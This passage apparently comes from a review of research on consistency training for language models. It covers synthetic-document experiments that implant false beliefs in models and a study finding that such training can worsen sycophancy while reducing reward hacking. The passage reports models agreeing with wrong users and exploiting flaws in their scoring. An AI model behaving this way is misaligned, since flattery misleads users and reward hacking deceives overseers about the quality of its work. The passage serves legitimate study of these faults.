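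### False beliefs that support one another

Coherence doesn't guarantee truth, since the claims of a conspiracy theory can all fit together. According to the paper, most such theories conflict with what a model learned in pretraining, so they should score badly. The paper leaves open whether this is always enough to single out the truth.

A method that looks for the best-fitting set of statements can reject a true statement if the model assigns higher confidence to a false one, as in the BeliefBank example. Akyürek and colleagues' method would then also train the model on the mistake.

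Slocum and colleagues trained models on invented documents that gave each false fact a detailed supporting story. They taught a reasoning model six such facts, then told it to think critically and look for contradictions. Thinking for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made little difference. In one response, the model mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

Training instilled the most implausible beliefs less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This fits the theory fairly well. Looking for conflicts can expose a false belief that contradicts much of what the model has learned, but it is much less useful against a plausible belief with plenty of support.

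### When consistency training makes a fault worse

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether training for consistency reinforces bad behaviour. They gave models a fault, had them produce new training examples with one of several consistency methods, trained them on those examples and measured the fault again. One fault was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The researchers created it by training models on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the model confirmed the answer. They then tested the models with users who were wrong.

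Sycophancy fell in only 25% of the 174 runs. A short version of Self-Refine, in which the model reviewed its draft and then trained on the revision, raised sycophancy by 7.8 percentage points, while training on first answers without any review lowered it by 0.7. Two other methods trained models to respond the same way whether or not the user had expressed a view, and these raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 and 18.8 points. The models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to repeat were often sycophantic too.

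This is what the second view predicts, but the results for other faults were different. Consistency training reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, in 63% of runs. In 72% of runs, it also reduced the broad misbehaviour that models had picked up from training on narrow bad advice. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens erratic ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared only a few faults, all of which they had created themselves.

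The harm also depended on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. It still increased when Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to choose which answers to train on, so a second language model isn't necessarily the reliable check that the third view requires.
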